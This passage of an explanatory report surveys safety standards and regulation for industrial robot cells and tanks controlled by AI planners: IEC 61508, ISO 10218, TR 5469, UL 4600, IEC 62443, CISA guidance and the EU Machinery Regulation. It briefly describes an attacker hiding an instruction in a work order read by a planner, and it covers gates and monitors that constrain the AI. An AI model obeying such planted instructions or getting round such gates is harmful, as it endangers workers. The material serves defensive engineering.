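Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million hours therefore takes about 3 million hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years. That is only just enough for SIL 2, and SIL 3 would take ten times as long. If the function fails once during the test, SIL 2 requires about 4.7 million hours, or roughly 540 years.

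A manufacturer could instead run 342 identical cells for one year, but their hours can be added together only if the cells have the same hardware, software and working conditions. A relevant software update during the year would restart the count.

An engineer could trigger the tank's switch 300 times in a few days, but those tests would reveal little about a contact that corrodes over five years, because they would all use the same fairly new switch in the same dry control cabinet. Waiting for 300 real demands would take 3,000 years at one every ten years.

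Design evidence therefore has to carry most of the argument. For hardware, engineers start with failure rates from large numbers of similar parts in use elsewhere. Suppose that the tank's probe, switch and relay together have two dangerous hidden faults per million hours. A fault that appears at a random time between yearly tests stays hidden for half a year on average. With λ for the fault rate and *T* for the hours between tests, the average probability of failure on demand is about:

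λ*T*/2 = 0.000002 × 8,760/2 ≈ 0.009

This just meets the limit of 0.01. If the plant tests the switch every two years, the probability rises to about 0.018 and the function drops to SIL 1, although nobody has changed the equipment. The registered record should therefore include the test interval along with the trip setting.

A second, separate switch adds less protection if a single fault can disable both. If each switch fails with probability 0.01 and the two never fail for the same reason, the probability that both fail is about 0.0001. If one fault in ten disables both, for example because they share a power supply, that probability rises to about 0.001, nearly all of it from the shared faults. Assessors therefore look closely at what the two switches have in common.

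Failure rates can't account for design mistakes, such as a trip setting that ignores the probe's delay. Such a mistake is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. IEC 61508 tries to prevent design mistakes with rules for how the work is done, including written specifications, reviews, controlled changes and assessors who must be more independent at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Nobody can convert a review into a failure rate, so a SIL looks more precise than the evidence behind it. Reviews are still necessary because a test finds a design mistake only if it creates the conditions that trigger it.

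A planner can undermine the calculation even when it is not part of the safety function. The figures for the tank's switch assume one demand every ten years, which leads to a release about once in 1,100 years. If an agent without a command gate overheats the tank once a month, a demand will usually occur within weeks of a hidden fault developing in the switch, long before the yearly test. Releases then become almost as frequent as hidden faults, at about one in 57 years. Although the gate receives little credit as a protection, it can keep the demand rate within what the engineers assumed.

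### Do the robot's safety functions meet the robot standards?

ISO 10218:2025 has one part for robot manufacturers and one for integrators. The 2011 edition had a general rule that safety functions should reach performance level d with a structure that tolerates a single fault, unless the risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 edition is more explicit about individual functions, such as the emergency stop, speed limits and separation monitoring. An assessor will therefore want a list of the functions the robot cell relies on, with the required and achieved performance level for each.

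Engineers also need evidence for the configuration. ISO 13849-1 requires them to protect safety parameters against unauthorised changes and data corruption, and to verify these parameters after loading. For the robot cell, the evidence would be the checksum, the list of people who may change the settings, and the report on the latest stop test. The 2025 robot standard also covers cyber security where it affects safety.

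Neither part of ISO 10218 is a standard for learned planners. A planner can produce a clumsy or pointless movement without violating the standard, provided that the cell's protections keep people safe whatever movement it produces.

Mobile robots fall under other standards. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many autonomous warehouse robots. It sets requirements for detecting people and for areas where a truck passes too close to a wall or rack for someone to get out of the way. An arm on a mobile base falls under both sets of rules, and engineers must consider the two movements together. If the base drives at 0.5 m/s while the arm reaches forward at 1.0 m/s, the gripper approaches a person standing ahead at 1.5 m/s.

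Robots that balance on legs are a harder case, because cutting the power makes them fall. A humanoid robot 1.7 m tall can hit someone almost 1.7 m away even if its feet stop at once, so its protected area has to include the space it could fall into. Its fallback might be to sit down or lower itself under control, which needs power and a working controller. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Until a finished standard covers these robots, engineers should keep people out of the area where one could fall.

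### Can a learned model be part of a safety function?

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, to control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and to help design safety functions. The robot cell's planner is an example of the second use.

The report lists several reasons why learned components are hard to verify. Often nobody can write a complete specification in advance. "Cut the power at 88 °C" is enough for the temperature switch, but a camera model that detects people would need a description of everyone who might enter the cell, including someone crouching behind a pallet. Engineers also can't isolate one behaviour from the others. If they retrain the model to recognise crouching people, its response to people standing up may change, so they have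 to repeat the earlier tests. Limited test coverage, unpredictable behaviour and gradual drift also make verification harder.

The test burden strengthens the already strong case for keeping learned models out of safety functions. To show with 95% confidence that a camera model misses a person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches, testers would need about 3,000 independent approaches without a miss. Three thousand video frames of the same worker crossing the cell would count as roughly one approach. A retrained model would need a new set of tests.

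The argument for allowing such models is that conventional sensors also miss hazards. A laser scanner near the floor detects legs but not an arm that reaches over the beam from outside. A camera model could detect the arm. Keeping the model out of the cell would avoid its errors but leave this hazard unguarded, unless the engineers raised the fence.

The difficulty also depends on what the model does. According to ISO/IEC, engineers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements if the model is based on a known scientific relationship and describes that relationship clearly and completely enough. A small model that estimates the tank's temperature from heater power and liquid level could meet this condition, because engineers can check its output against the heat balance. They can't check a model that detects people in images this way, because no equation describes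 what a person looks like in an image.

The report's additional measures include detecting when the AI is failing and switching to an alternative, adding a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, and using several different components for the same task. The supervision function resembles the monitor and fallback that ASTM F3269 describes for aircraft. These measures reduce dependence on the model, but two camera models trained on similar pictures may still miss the same crouching worker.

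Like a model at the gate, a camera model in the robot cell should be allowed to add stops but never to cancel one the scanner triggered. The engineers claim no risk reduction for the model, so if it misses a person, the cell is still as safe as it was without the camera. If only a learned model could detect a hazard, a fence or a slower robot would usually be easier to justify than a claim about the model's miss rate.

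TR 5469 gives information rather than the requirements a standard would set, as the certification company Nemko points out. An assessor can therefore use it as a checklist but can't certify a product to it. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements but was still unfinished in the first half of 2026. In May, the German standards institute DIN listed Part 1 as a project in its entry *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples of application, and the committee vote on it closed on 11 April. Committee drafts can still change, so a plant shouldn't write one into a contract as if it were final.

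### Does the whole argument hold together?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The evidence can include a stop test to show that the robot brakes in time and a checksum to show that nobody has edited a file.

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of products that move without human supervision, such as self-driving cars and mining vehicles. According to UL, it lists the topics a safety case has to address, including risk analysis, tool qualification, data integrity and the product's whole life cycle. It sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both conform while accepting very different risks. The standard isn't mainly meant for fixed robot arms in factories, but checking a robot cell's safety case against its list of topics can still reveal gaps.

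*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), provides ready-made patterns for such arguments. The guidance, now in version 1.1, has eight stages. Engineers define the operating context, find hazardous scenarios, decide how the system should operate safely, and turn this into safety requirements. They then justify the design, deal with possible failures, plan for operation outside the defined context, and verify the result.

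At its top level, York's pattern splits the claim "this system is safe enough" into one claim for operation within the defined context and one for operation outside it. This is useful for the robot cell because much of the danger arises outside normal production, for example when a sensor fails or a technician opens the door.

A safety case for the cell with the heavier gripper could begin like this:

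| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found the hazards that matter | Hazard analysis; reports of near misses | A near miss with a cause missing from the analysis |
| The robot stops before it reaches a person | Stop tests at 0.8 m/s with the heaviest part; separation calculation | A longer stop than the calculation allows |
| The protective stop reaches performance level d | Failure calculation; tests with one channel disconnected | A single fault that prevents the stop |
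| The gate releases only permitted commands | Tests with paired states and disturbed signals | A forbidden command in the log of released commands |
| The cell stays safe outside normal production | Tests with missing signals, in teaching mode and with an expired record | A planner command that the gate accepts in teaching mode |
| The cell still matches its record | Checksums, firmware versions and inspection of the hardware | A tool, file or wire that differs from the record |

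York's patterns also mark where the engineers must argue that the evidence itself can be trusted. For the stop test, they would have to show that the gripper held the heaviest permitted part and that the brakes were as warm as they get in production. For a list of hazards, they would have to argue that the analysts searched thoroughly enough.

Critics say that safety cases can become paperwork. A well-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. It had been completed only recently when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that people had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. The safety case had left many hazards unresolved and missed the fire risk it should have found.

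The format can encourage this mistake, because people who start with the claim "the cell is safe" tend to look for supporting evidence. The right-hand column in the table counteracts this, because they have to fill it with results that would prove them wrong. The reviewer should be someone who didn't write the case and has the authority to keep the cell switched off. Linking the case to the registered record also helps, because when a stop test lapses, every claim that relies on it then lapses too.

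A safety case can't be better than the tests and analyses it cites. York's guidance assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", and it covers only the work before the system goes into operation. In the robot cell, the brakes wear and people find ways around the door switch once operation begins, so the plant needs its own procedure to keep the case up to date.

*Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) reports that IEEE P2817, a draft guide to verifying autonomous systems at every stage of their life, is nearing completion after six years.

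### Could an attacker change the limits or the commands?

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install their own code on them. A key switch on the controllers had been left in the position that allowed reprogramming. The malware, later known as Triton, caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down. Attackers can therefore threaten a safety function directly, even when no AI system is connected to it.

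IEC 62443 is the main series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Under it, engineers group systems with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between zones, called conduits. In the robot cell, the planner could have one zone, the gate and PLC a second, and the safety controller a third. The gate would sit on the only conduit from the planner to the PLC, and the planner would have no connection to the safety controller.

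The series has four security levels. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 protects against attackers with extensive resources and detailed knowledge of industrial systems. Unlike a SIL, a security level doesn't correspond to a failure rate, because attackers choose when and where to attack and may exploit the same weakness in every cell at once.

Several requirements in Part 3-3, which covers complete control systems, apply directly to a command gate:

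- The system has to check the form and content of inputs that affect the process.
- Outputs should go to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation.
- At the higher levels, actions with serious consequences can require approval from two people.
- Security measures must not prevent essential functions, which include safety functions, from working.

The last requirement supports the rule that a stop bypasses the gate's checks.

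Complying with IEC 62443 doesn't show that a limit is correct or that an authorised agent's request is sensible. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a work order that the planner reads, and the resulting command would come from a genuine account over an approved connection. In that case, the gate's limits and state checks matter more than the planner's identity.

The most specific official guidance on this problem is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine cyber security agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. It advises owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop" because of safety and the delay of AI systems, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional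 safety".

The agencies recommend fail-safe mechanisms that let AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". A process that relies on AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should define the thresholds at which this happens. Owners should also update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover failures of the AI system and ways to bypass or replace it. In the robot cell, an operator would need to know how to disconnect the planner and run the conveyor by hand. The agencies warn that staff can lose such skills if they rely on AI too much, so operators should practise them regularly.

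An operator in the loop can review a new work order, but not a command that becomes outdated in 10 milliseconds. For fast decisions, the people who set the limits in advance have most of the control. The guidance allows for this by recommending safe operating bounds and safety thresholds for AI that directly affects control.

The agencies want logs to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. An investigator could then tell whether the planner or an operator requested a particular speed. The agencies also advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. If a monitor raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours and a real fault occurs once every 10,000 hours, operators will see ten false alarms for every real one and may stop responding.

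Some of the agencies' advice fits systems that only read data better than systems that give commands. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI no permanent way back in, and their detailed monitoring example is a maintenance model with read-only access. A planner that sets conveyor speeds has to send commands into the network, so the plant can't follow this advice completely. It can come close by letting the planner send only a small set of commands through the gate.

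According to CISA, plants with more mature processes can also move from fixed thresholds towards anomaly detection. For the tank, this would be a reasonable additional warning, but it shouldn't replace the 88 °C trip, because a model trained on many slow rises might classify a slow rise to 95 °C as normal.

The guidance is voluntary. It notes that current AI standards mainly address office and business systems, which leaves owners of industrial equipment to adapt them.

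### What does EU law require from January 2027?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the directive of 2006. Manufacturers must meet its health and safety requirements before they sell a machine or put it into service. The robot cell's owner could count as a manufacturer too, because the definition includes companies that build machines for their own use.

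Several requirements closely match the parts of a registered safety envelope. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. In the robot cell, a planner therefore may not rewrite its own speed limit.

The regulation also requires a machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to be able to provide this information at any time. The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software and configuration, whether or not they were legitimate. Logs of interventions and of new safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.

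For the operating state, the regulation requires that operators be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone before a start, or that the control system prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people and give them time to leave or prevent the start. Protective devices must stay fully effective or trigger a stop, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. The regulation doesn't specify how old a sensor signal may be or whether the gate or the PLC should make the last check.

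Additional rules apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying autonomy. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data about the software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

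Six categories need an assessment by an independent body, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. They include safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning and learned safety systems built into a machine. In the robot cell, a camera model that stops the robot when it detects a person might fall into these categories, but the planner doesn't because it performs no safety function.

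The uncertainty arises because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after installation. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it also covers trained models that no longer change, because their complex behaviour evolved during training. The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "evolving", although the broad one better addresses the concern about unpredictable behaviour. Because a consultancy's opinion has no legal force, a manufacturer whose safety function uses a camera-image model that no longer changes should ask an assessment body which reading it applies before the design is final.

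A company that adds an AI planner to an existing cell takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer if the change is a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the original manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A planner that only chooses among speeds the cell already permits is unlikely to meet this definition. A planner that moves the robot into a new area may well meet it if the plant has to add a scanner and change the safety control system.

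The 2026 Omnibus changed how these rules relate to the EU's AI Act. Originally, a machine with a high-risk AI safety component would have had to meet the detailed requirements of both laws. The EU has now moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so the technical requirements for such AI will come through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, a type of secondary law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, human oversight, logs and the reporting of serious incidents.

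EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that the details still depend on what the delegated acts contain. No harmonised standards for AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until they do, a manufacturer can use harmonised standards for the AI Act, where these exist, to show that a high-risk AI system conforms. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers in the meantime to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology.

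EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the move away from the AI Act's general rules. The concern is reasonable because the delegated acts could be weaker than the rules they replace. However, a single procedure also has a safety benefit. A camera model's safety depends on the robot's speed and braking distance, and one assessor who examines the whole machine is more likely to notice a mismatch than two working separately.

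The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply even if the delegated acts have not yet been adopted. A robot cell that enters service in February 2027 needs documented limits, identifiable software and protection against dangerous changes. A machine lawfully placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 can stay on the market under the old directive.

### The documents side by side

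None of these documents describes a complete command gate. The last column of the table shows where a plant needs evidence from another source.

| Document | Status | Limits | Record | State check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Voluntary unless a law, licence or contract requires them | Failure targets; trip settings for process plants | Specification, test results and changes | Sensors and fault detection in the safety function | Whether a planner's ordinary commands are sensible |
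| ISO 13849-1 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Performance level for each safety function | Design evidence and protected parameters | Fault detection in the safety function | Process hazards; verification of learned models |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Speed, separation, force and pressure | Safety configuration and stopping data | Mode, guards and people near the robot | Learned planners; robots that balance on legs |
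| TR 5469, from ISO/IEC | Information only | Supervision that keeps AI within safe limits | Documents for the AI and safety life cycles | Detection of trouble that triggers a switch away from AI | Requirements that an assessor could certify |
| UL 4600, from UL | Voluntary | Risk analysis, but no acceptable risk level | Safety case for the whole life cycle | Evidence that the product senses its surroundings well enough | Pass/fail criteria; details of security |
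| SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues | Voluntary | Operating context and rules for safe operation | Safety case up to deployment | Recognition of the edge of the operating context | A definition of "sufficiently safe"; safety management in operation |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Checks on inputs; predetermined outputs after an attack | User accounts, logs and controlled changes | Protection of signals and commands against tampering | Whether the limits are correct |
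| Joint guidance, from CISA and partners | Voluntary | Safe operating bounds and fallback thresholds | List of AI components; logs with a separate AI identity | Monitoring and comparison with other sensors | Numerical limits; a check when a command takes effect |
| Machinery Regulation, from the European Union | Binding in the EU from 20 January 2027 | Limits of safety functions; task and movement space | Software versions, evidence of changes, logs for one or five years | No start with someone in the danger zone, or a warning first | Maximum signal age; detailed AI requirements until the delegated acts apply |
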